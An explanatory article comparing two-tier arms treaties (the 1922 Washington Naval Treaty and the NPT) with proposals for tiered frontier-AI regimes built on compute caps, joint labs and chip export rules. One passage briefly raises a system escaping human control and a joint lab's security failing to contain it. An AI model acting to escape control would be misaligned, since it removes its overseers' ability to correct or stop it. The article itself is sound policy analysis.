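# Two-tier arms control treaties as precedents for a tiered AI regime

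## What is a two-tier arms control treaty?

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. A two-tier treaty gives its parties different rights over the same technology, for a fixed term or permanently. The upper tier is allowed more of the technology than the lower tier, which may be allowed none. The best-known examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which rationed battleships among five navies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which accepts nuclear weapons in five states and forbids them to its other members. Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would create the same kind of division by letting one joint project work on the most powerful systems and requiring every other developer to stay below a limit.

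*Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, credits the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin with the most widely used definition of arms control. In their 1961 book, they argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, reducing the cost and risk of competing in weapons, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Rivals can serve these interests without agreeing to equal terms. An agreement that leaves one rival weaker can still benefit both if the weaker one would have done worse without it, and every two-tier treaty that states have signed freely depends on that condition.

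### Equal limits, bans and unequal limits

The simplest arms control treaty between two rivals sets the same limits for both. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union could each deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft AI treaty with notes on its precedents. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), allowed each side two bases for shooting down incoming missiles, and the two governments later cut that to one.

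Equality in the 1972 treaty was a result of bargaining. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of what governments seek from arms control negotiations, recounts that in 1971 the US Defense Department began to press for four American bases to every Soviet one. American negotiators fell back to two to one, but the Soviets kept insisting on equal numbers, and President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else. It is hard to see why either of two states would accept a lower limit when each can match what the other builds.

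A ban goes further and forbids the weapon to everyone, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Bans are simple, and Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. But compliance with a ban may go unchecked. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, note that major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Nearly 40 percent of the 128 arms control agreements in their study have no oversight.

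Arms control treaties can set unequal limits in two ways. Under a **ratio tier**, every state may have the weapon, but each has a different ceiling. Under a **status tier**, only some states may have the weapon. A dissatisfied state under a ratio tier can ask for a few more ships, and the others can compromise by granting part of the request. Under a status tier, they can't compromise this way, because a state that wants to move up is asking for the right to have the weapon at all.

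The Washington Naval Treaty set its tiers by ratio. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. It limited each party's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, which gave France and Italy each 44 percent of the American tonnage instead of 33 percent. Other rules were the same for all five parties. None could build or acquire a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, and no capital ship could carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice.

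The NPT assigns its tiers by status. States began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in 1970. The text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, and no other state can qualify because the date has passed. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A conference in 1995 extended the treaty indefinitely, and *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* puts its membership at 191 states, more than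 any other arms limitation agreement. The treaty has lasted 56 years, but members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews's *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The two treaties also differ in what they control. The naval treaty restricted which warships a navy could build and keep, but did not try to stop the spread of the technology behind them. Each government had to tell the others which ships it was replacing and the dimensions and building dates of the new ones, but the treaty provided for no inspectors. The NPT also covers material that could be used to make a bomb. For this reason, Lamberth and Scharre classify non-proliferation treaties separately from bans and numerical limits, most of which leave the underlying technology open to everyone.

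### Why a state would sign for less

The most straightforward reason for a weaker state to accept a lower limit is fear of an open race. If a navy can afford to build only half as many ships as its rival, a treaty that fixes it at 60 percent of the rival's strength is an improvement, even if the ratio is galling. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation in 1921, reasoned in a similar way. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return for limits on Japan's. The Americans gave up more tonnage than anyone else, with 771,000 tons of capital ships compared with Japan's 415,000, by the count in Arms Control Wonk (2012).

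A state may also worry more about a neighbor than about the states in the upper tier. A country that renounces nuclear weapons under the NPT gets the same promise from every neighbor that joins. If it mainly fears one neighbor, it may tolerate distant American or Russian arsenals to keep that neighbor from getting nuclear weapons.

The lower tier also receives concessions in return, usually on something other than the weapon being limited. The United States agreed in 1922 not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* judges that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia despite its lower limit on battleships. In the NPT, the lower tier receives access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

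And some states sign because others pressure them. The clearest cases are settlements after a war, such as Rome's disarmament of Carthage or the limits that the Treaty of Versailles put on Germany. Milder pressure is harder to tell from a bargain. The same study presents the naval treaty as an exchange of advantages and describes the ratio as something the United States and Britain imposed on Japan. These descriptions can both be true, since a state may accept the advantages offered because it can't realistically refuse the terms. The relative weight of pressure and bargaining matters because a lower-tier state that signed under pressure has a reason to reopen the matter once it is stronger.

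The parties may also disagree about how long the arrangement will last. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes governments that want stability, which tend to see a treaty as a permanent fix, from those that want advantage, which tend to see it as a tool to discard when conditions change. The US government contained both views in 1972. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency thought they were ending competition in missile defense. Defense Department officials thought they were restraining the Soviets until American technology improved and Congress became more supportive. A two-tier treaty could easily rest on a similar misunderstanding, with the upper tier considering its lead permanent and the lower tier considering it temporary.

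Unequal limits are hard to get even when states have these motives. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They argue that nuclear arsenals have survived, while a ban on chemical weapons has been fairly effective, because nuclear arms are far more useful politically. The 1922 and 1968 treaties are unusual because they covered capital ships and nuclear weapons, which were about the most valued weapons of their day.

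### Frontier AI and compute caps

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system drops out of the category as better ones appear. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for models capable enough to pose a severe risk to public safety.

Developers make such a system by training it, which means running vast amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It interests people who design regulation because it depends on hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the argument that governments can control advanced chips more easily than data and algorithms, because chips are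 physical objects from a concentrated supply chain while data and algorithms are intangible. Several of the proposals Hatz reviews treat chips much as nuclear safeguards treat uranium.

A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute, or on the hardware a developer may hold. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, for example, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Each member state would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP within its jurisdiction to the treaty's oversight body before they start, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A single processor doing a thousand trillion operations a second would reach the lower threshold in under four months and the upper one in about 32 years. Large developers reach these thresholds far sooner by running many thousands of processors at once.

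That cap would be the same for every country, so it is an equal limit like START's, even though the draft lets a two-thirds majority of its executive council authorize exceptions. A tiered AI regime would set a cap for every AI developer, public or private, except one joint lab run by several governments.

Most of these developers are companies, and neither treaty had companies as parties. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes frontier laboratories as actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organizations can write rules for them.

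### What two cases can and cannot show

People already draw opposite lessons from this history. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as warnings. It argues that both began as mere talk, so American officials should talk to China about AI but take care not to drift into enforceable limits. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk presenting a proposed treaty, cites earlier agreements to show that states have done comparable things "to some extent", but warns the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy.

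The speaker's use is safer because a single case is enough to prove that something can happen. Five naval powers accepted limits on their most important ships, three of them at levels well below the highest, and more than 180 states renounced a weapon that five others kept. A single case can also show one way a treaty can fail, in enough detail for drafters to guard against it. Hatz adds that such warnings can be useful even when the technologies differ, since it helps to learn that a nuclear method would not work for AI.

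The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to AI, a general-purpose capability in which states compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is an argument against treaties that would count AI weapons. It is weaker against a compute cap, which limits one of those inputs. It remains an open question whether a state would accept a cap on something its whole economy uses.

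Two cases are too few to establish how often two-tier treaties succeed. If we start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then count the NPT as a success and the naval treaty as a failure, the 95 percent probability range for the success rate runs from about 9 to about 91 percent. Counting the naval treaty as a success, because it limited battleships for thirteen years, moves the range to roughly 29 to 99 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how we score one treaty. The two treaties are also not a random sample. Both are famous and both were signed, while unequal bargains that collapsed in negotiation do not appear in any list of agreements, including the 128 that Tefera and colleagues studied.

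Comparing the two treaties with each other is risky for a related reason. The NPT has lasted more than four times as long as the naval treaty did. Its status tier might explain the difference, but so might its inspectors, its nearly universal membership, or the weapon it covers. The withdrawal rules might also explain it, since the NPT carries on when one member leaves, whereas notice from any one member ended the 1922 treaty for all five. With only one treaty of each kind, we can't vary one feature while holding the others fixed, and we can't observe how many battleships the five powers would have built without the naval treaty.

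## What would a tiered AI regime look like?

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, have written the most detailed designs for a tiered AI regime. The designs differ on how high the compute cap is, who may train models above it, who controls the joint lab, and what everyone else gets for staying below the cap.

### One lab and a moratorium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out an early design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They proposed a global moratorium on training advanced general-purpose systems, except at one highly secure facility. They suggested capping training runs elsewhere at 10^24 FLOP, which they thought suited the frontier models of the time, and lowering the cap as better algorithms let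 developers achieve more with the same compute. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and member states would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The upper tier in this design is an institution rather than a group of states. The NPT lets five governments keep their own arsenals, whereas MAGIC would require every government to stop frontier training at home, including the United States and China, which the paper suggests as possible champions of the project. Inequality between states would then depend on who works in MAGIC's lab, who sees its research and who directs it. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would pick researchers for their expertise, screen them for security and conflicts of interest, and try to keep the group international. They don't specify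 voting shares, which a government would probably want to know before closing its own frontier projects.

In return, the lower tier would keep narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, and would receive the lab's scientific results. The paper predicts that these results will come first, as extensions of work like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. If the lab later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the profits equitably. The promise to share scientific results is fairly easy to believe because, as the paper notes, sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing, but there is no formula for dividing the profits.

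*Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk from AI, gives MAGIC the same exclusive mandate. Under its plan, the lab depends on the cap on all other developers, because without it the lab's researchers would be racing them and would have little time to study how to control what they build.

### The objection to exempting the lab

The usual argument for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. Critics of MAGIC point out that this applies to an international laboratory as much as to a company or the US military. If a system escapes human control, it hardly matters who trained it, and the laboratory's security may not contain it.

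The critics also see a dilemma in where to put the cap. If training somewhat above it would clearly be safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If nobody can be sure it would be safe, the joint lab shouldn't exceed it either. They add that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but will resent one that lets a supposedly more responsible group do the dangerous thing.

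Hausenloy and colleagues rely on a procedure to make the exemption safe. MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as the largest existing ones, which then meant OpenAI's GPT-4, and rework them until researchers could prove them safe. Only then would it build slightly more capable ones. If the proof failed, the lab would stop and wait for new evidence, which a company with competitors can rarely do but MAGIC could because it would have a legal monopoly.

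This deals well with the danger from haste. It does less about ignorance, because the rule for stopping only works if the lab can recognize an unsafe system in time. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer kinds of system it describes, and that the research could itself be hazardous. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful if it leaked.

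### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published a far more specific design, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Intelsat was the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already argued that Intelsat was a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or science. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to check.

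The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The chip industry depends on the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He presumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder, so China could become an ordinary member instead.

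All members would agree to stop frontier training outside the joint project. The draft treaty caps such training at 10^27 FLOP. A member could exceed the cap only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. This makes the rule closer to a licensing system than a ban.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it worthwhile because a developer with a large lead could pause at dangerous moments. The objection to MAGIC therefore applies more strongly to this project, which would start by going beyond the existing level of capability rather than starting at it, as MAGIC would.

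Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally by country and half by population. Non-founding members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought describes the core idea of the plan as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project from day to day.

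Those few decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on the values it learns, when to deploy a model, and whether to amend the treaty. They require two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

The omission matters because it could determine whether the United States can pass major decisions alone. The United States has a veto either way, because everyone else together holds only 48 percent. If all the equity carried votes, it would need almost 15 more points to pass a major decision, which would take nearly all the other founders or a good number of outside members. But shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly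 two-thirds. It could then make every decision alone unless the founders' rule stopped it.

MacAskill adds safeguards to the voting rules in case the US government tries to seize the project once it succeeds. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that leaders of all the founding states could use. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part of it, so that unlocking it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. These measures would let allies stop the United States from using the system alone, but would not let them force it to share.

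| Class | Equity | Say in decisions | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Decides ordinary matters alone, veto over major ones | Half the data centers, largest share of profit |
| Eight other founders | 15% in total | Votes, kill switches, joint check on major decisions | Profit, frontier chips |
| Other member states | Whatever they buy of the 23% on sale | Votes in proportion | Profit, frontier chips |
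| Companies and individuals | Whatever they buy of the 23% on sale | None | Profit |
| Non-members in good standing | Part of the 10% reserve | None | Paid access to some models, AI trade, a pledge to respect their sovereignty |
| States not in good standing | None | None | None, and no AI-related trade |

The regime has two classes for training. Only the project may train above the cap, and everyone else is barred, including the American government and American companies acting on their own. For control and benefits, it has five tiers of states, with private investors as a sixth class. The training rule creates a status tier, while the votes create something like a ratio tier. A country can rise by buying equity, but it can't become a founder, and no purchase would remove the American majority.

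To stay in good standing, a non-member must not try to train above the cap without permission, and must not attack members, including by cyberattack. The equity reward is small. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026 percent of the project from the half of the reserve that is split equally. That could still be a lot of money if AGI did most of the world's work, but the threat of losing AI-related trade would probably matter more to most governments.

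MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Katō accepted Japan's lower ratio for similar reasons.

The terms would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat also began on interim terms that its members later renegotiated. A deadline gives lower-tier members something to wait for, but by then the project may already have AGI and the United States may need its partners' chips and money much less. The United States would also still hold a veto over amendments.

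### Limiting chips instead of training

A regime could also create tiers by restricting the supply of hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet an international agency's safeguards. The agreement sets no ceiling on training for states that comply. A state cut off from supply would fall behind even if it had a stockpile, because chips go out of date within a few years. Few states would have to take part, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

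A country could join the upper tier by regulating its developers properly, whereas the NPT's upper tier is closed to new members. Belfield still expects critics to call the divide unfair, as they do with the NPT, and thinks that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. In principle, certification would give China a way around the export controls that now restrict its access to advanced chips. However, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and a path to certification would be worth little to China if the agency excluded it.

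The same paper describes a joint lab, a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter program, which had three levels of partner based on how much each contributed. The lab would start with a pilot project. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Other developers could use smaller systems or build on the partnership's models. No law would stop them from training frontier models, but they would lack the chips to do so.

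Allies would get less than under Intelsat for AGI. Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting them, and the allies' main protection would be the ability to leave. They would get access to the trained models online or through licensed organizations in their countries. Belfield rules out a joint project with China as infeasible and undesirable because of the risk of espionage.

### A coalition of middle powers

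A state that dislikes its place in such a regime might try to build its own frontier AI with others in the same position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership isn't a two-tier treaty, because it wouldn't cap any country's AI development. It responds to a division that already exists in practice, in which the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

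Members would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers. They would get guaranteed access to the resulting models and some licensing rights, which might be scaled to each member's contribution. The argument for this arrangement is that the alternatives are worse. Countries that rely on American or Chinese systems risk losing access or handing over sensitive data, and countries that avoid those systems risk falling behind economically and militarily.

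It is doubtful that the partnership could reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues put American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other G7 members at about 79,000 combined, or 7 percent of the American total. In 1922, even France and Italy received 33 percent of the American battleship tonnage. Europe plans five sites of at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that clever methods can make up for some of the difference, and that members would gain bargaining power even without taking the lead.

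MacAskill lists a rival "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that American allies could use to get better terms. Belfield thinks an allied project without the United States would be second-best but credible enough to give them some leverage. A tiered treaty that banned outside frontier training would remove this option, so the allies have the most leverage before they sign.

### The same cap for everyone

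*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts most strongly with these plans. It would hold every party to the thresholds in the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 10^24 FLOP for the ban and 10^22 for monitoring. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of additional training on existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power together outside monitored facilities. With that much computing power, a training run would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

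Scher and colleagues would exempt no lab from the ban, because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. But they would allow for a globally monitored development project later, as one possible condition for lifting the ban. Their disagreement with MAGIC is therefore partly about timing. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the joint lab to learn how to build AI safely, while Scher and colleagues want strong evidence of safety before anyone resumes development.

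Even with equal caps, the United States and China would have more power than the other parties. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the agreement. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at every monitored training run and approve it in writing, so an Indian company could train a medium-sized model only if both countries agreed. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, 30 days without a response from the oversight body would count as approval. The technical body could also permit runs above the cap for uses such as medical technology, again subject to either country's veto. Countries outside the agreement would be in a lower tier, because its parties would deny them AI chips and the means to make them.

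Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. A tiered regime shifts that sacrifice from the leading country to the others, which is why MacAskill thinks his plan is feasible only if the United States has a majority share.

### How high is the cap?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI, four of which specify thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest threshold for an outright ban on training, 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both set it at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest figure, and require licences from 10^25. MacAskill's cap is also 10^27. The MAGIC paper, which Miotti co-wrote, had suggested 10^24 less than two years earlier.

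GPT-4 took about 2 x 10^25 FLOP to train, by Belfield's figures. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 would therefore forbid training runs of a size that one company had already reached by 2023, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. A cap of 10^27 would be 50 times GPT-4's total, and in 2024 Belfield expected frontier runs to reach that level between about 2025 and 2028. Countries could agree to the higher cap more easily because most would give up only something they haven't yet done, but it leaves less margin for error if dangerous abilities appear sooner than expected.

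A fixed cap also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over six years from now, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what one of 10^27 FLOP achieves today. Scher and colleagues would slow this progress by restricting research into better training methods, while MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would adjust the cap.

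Adjusting limits poses a particular problem in a tiered regime, because the upper tier may control the lower tier's limit. MacAskill's draft leaves the threshold to the joint project and does not list changing it among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower everyone else's cap by itself. The naval powers, by contrast, wrote their tonnages into the treaty.

Two of the proposals also limit how fast a developer's hardware may run. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre anything above 10^20. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take just over three years at the first limit and about 116 days at the second. A speed limit gives inspectors more time to notice a forbidden run before it finishes.

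### What the designs take from the two treaties

Few of these proposals cite the nuclear and naval treaties as examples of inequality. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's, which warns of a shared danger and promises to share peaceful benefits. They also compare their main obligation with the NPT's first article, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. Theirs is stronger because it requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence anywhere. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty because it set limits below existing levels, so navies had to scrap ships.

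Belfield comes closest to using the NPT as a two-tier precedent. Belfield's rule on chips follows Article III of the treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without safeguards. MacAskill draws on Intelsat, and the bridge-power plan draws on CERN and Airbus. The MAGIC paper cites the Montreal Protocol for phasing out a dangerous technology, the Manhattan Project for secrecy, and a trade agreement on patents for giving poorer countries access to medicines.

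The wider literature has a similar gap. Hatz finds that researchers who propose limits on military AI draw on the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, on START, and on the chemical and biological weapons conventions. None of these agreements has an upper tier.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines both the NPT and the naval treaty, but focuses on how they end. None of the agreements it surveys sets out conditions under which its work would be complete and its limits could be lifted. They deal mainly with states that want to withdraw before that point. For a compute cap, Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. MacAskill's plan sets a deadline but leaves its members to negotiate the conditions.

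## How did the Washington Naval Treaty set unequal fleets, and why did Japan accept less?

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan, which had the three largest navies, were entering a building race that none of them could comfortably afford. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history. Britain had begun work on four huge battlecruisers. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and its naval budget had risen nearly fivefold since 1917 (Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, 2022). The United States invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to discuss naval limits in Washington, reasoning that the five countries controlled most of the world's armament.

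### Hughes's proposal

Delegates to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had resolved that limits on armaments would be desirable. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap.

His plan, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, rested on four principles. The navies would stop all capital-ship building, scrap some older ships, set limits that took account of existing strength, and use capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a whole navy. The United States would give up 15 ships under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older battleships, about 846,000 tons in all. Britain would give up its four new battlecruisers and 19 older ships, about 583,000 tons. Japan would give up seven new ships and ten older ones, about 449,000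 tons, and abandon plans for eight more.

These cuts were a little over 60 percent of what the United States and Japan each had afloat or in progress, and about half of what Britain had. Cutting two navies by the same percentage leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so Hughes could offer the largest cut in tons without giving up America's lead over Japan.

After the cuts, Britain would have 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. Nobody would build another for ten years. After that, the treaty capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Several later accounts give the ceilings as 500,000 and 300,000 tons.

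Hughes also wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for smaller warships, with separate totals for submarines and for cruisers and destroyers, but that part failed. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and that France led the opposition to a British attempt to ban submarines. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Hughes never proposed limiting naval aircraft, because a navy could too easily adapt commercial ones.

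### What the treaty allowed

| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacements | Ceiling on aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 501,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,000 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 183,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

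The ships and tonnages come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, and the fleet tonnages are rounded to the nearest thousand. Some of the fleet figures are in metric tons, which are 1.6 percent lighter than the tons used for the ceilings.

The 5:5:3 ratio applied to the ceilings on replacement tonnage, so the fleets the navies kept did not match it exactly. Once the United States and Britain had finished the new ships the treaty allowed them, they would have about 526,000 and 559,000 tons. Japan's ten ships would then equal about 57 percent of the American total and 54 percent of the British. France and Italy, whose equal ceilings became a separate dispute, both started above their limits and would shrink to them as their old ships wore out.

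A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion. A building holiday barred navies from starting new capital ships until 12 November 1931, except for two British battleships and some French and Italian tonnage from 1927. A navy could dispose of a surplus ship by sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, it had to remove the ship's guns, ammunition, aiming instruments and radio, along with either the side armor or the engines. It then had another year to finish disposing of the ship. These rules made cheating difficult even without inspectors, since a battleship without guns or engines is hard to return to service quickly.

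Each power could also convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

### How the Americans justified the ratio

Hughes argued that governments had to end the naval competition at once rather than agree on how to continue it, because each building program gave a rival a reason to start another. "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now," he told the delegates (*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, The National Interest). If every country stops where it is, existing strength sets the shares, so nobody has to decide what each country deserves.

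Hughes made this explicit in a telegram about a week later, after Katō, the head of Japan's delegation, asked for slightly more than 60 percent because of Japan's geographical position. U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* explains that the Americans had counted the ships rather than selected a ratio for Japan. Hughes wrote that a strict count would have put Japan nearer to 50 percent than 60, and that the Americans had rounded up to be generous. He argued that if governments could claim tonnage according to their national needs, they would soon be competing again.

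Hughes's rule made a good deal of sense, because every admiral can describe a need for more ships and no neutral method exists for comparing the defense of Hawaii with the defense of Formosa. But it also favored the United States, which had the most ships under construction and wanted to count them.

Somogyi and Blanton (2022), historians at the US Navy, give another reason for the larger American and British shares. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, they point out that both countries had colonies and major interests in the Atlantic as well as the Pacific, whereas Japan could keep its fleet in one ocean. This is a reasonable defense of the ratio, but Hughes could hardly rely on it while telling Japan that national needs did not count.

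The remaining justification was money. President Harding told the delegates that if nobler motives failed, the excessive cost of armaments should persuade them. All five governments would save, and Japan's savings were especially welcome because its building program was straining its finances. But saving money was a reason to have limits, and little reason to give some countries lower limits than others, since five equal fleets of 175,000 tons would have saved far more.

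### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

Katō accepted Hughes's plan in principle and said that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to The Spectator (1921). The dispute was over ten percentage points in the size of Japan's fleet relative to theirs.

Both navies' war plans assumed that an American fleet would cross the Pacific and fight a great battle in Asian waters. Japanese planners held that an attacker needed an advantage of about 50 percent to win it, or 1.5 tons for every ton of the defender's. With the American fleet at 525,000 tons, the two ratios work out as follows:

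- At 70 percent, Japan would have 367,500 tons. The American advantage would be 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43 to 1, slightly too little to attack.
- At 60 percent, Japan would have 315,000 tons. The American advantage would be 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67 to 1, comfortably enough.

The dividing line is two-thirds of the American tonnage, or 350,000 tons. By this reasoning, a ratio of 70 percent was purely defensive, since Japan would be far too weak to attack the United States but just strong enough to defend itself against an American attack. American planners could use the same arithmetic to argue that 70 percent was too high, because a fleet that couldn't win a battle in the western Pacific couldn't save the Philippines, then an American possession.

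The two positions were only 52,500 tons apart, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The 50 percent rule was too rough to support such a fine distinction. Sixty percent was enough for Japan if an attacker needed an advantage of 1.7 to 1, but even 70 percent was too little if the attacker needed only 1.4 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the whole American fleet would arrive ready to fight. If a tenth of it stayed behind, broke down or sank on the way, the American advantage over a 60 percent Japanese fleet would fall from 1.67 to exactly 1.5. Japan could therefore compensate for the lower ratio by making the crossing harder.

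### The freeze on Pacific fortifications

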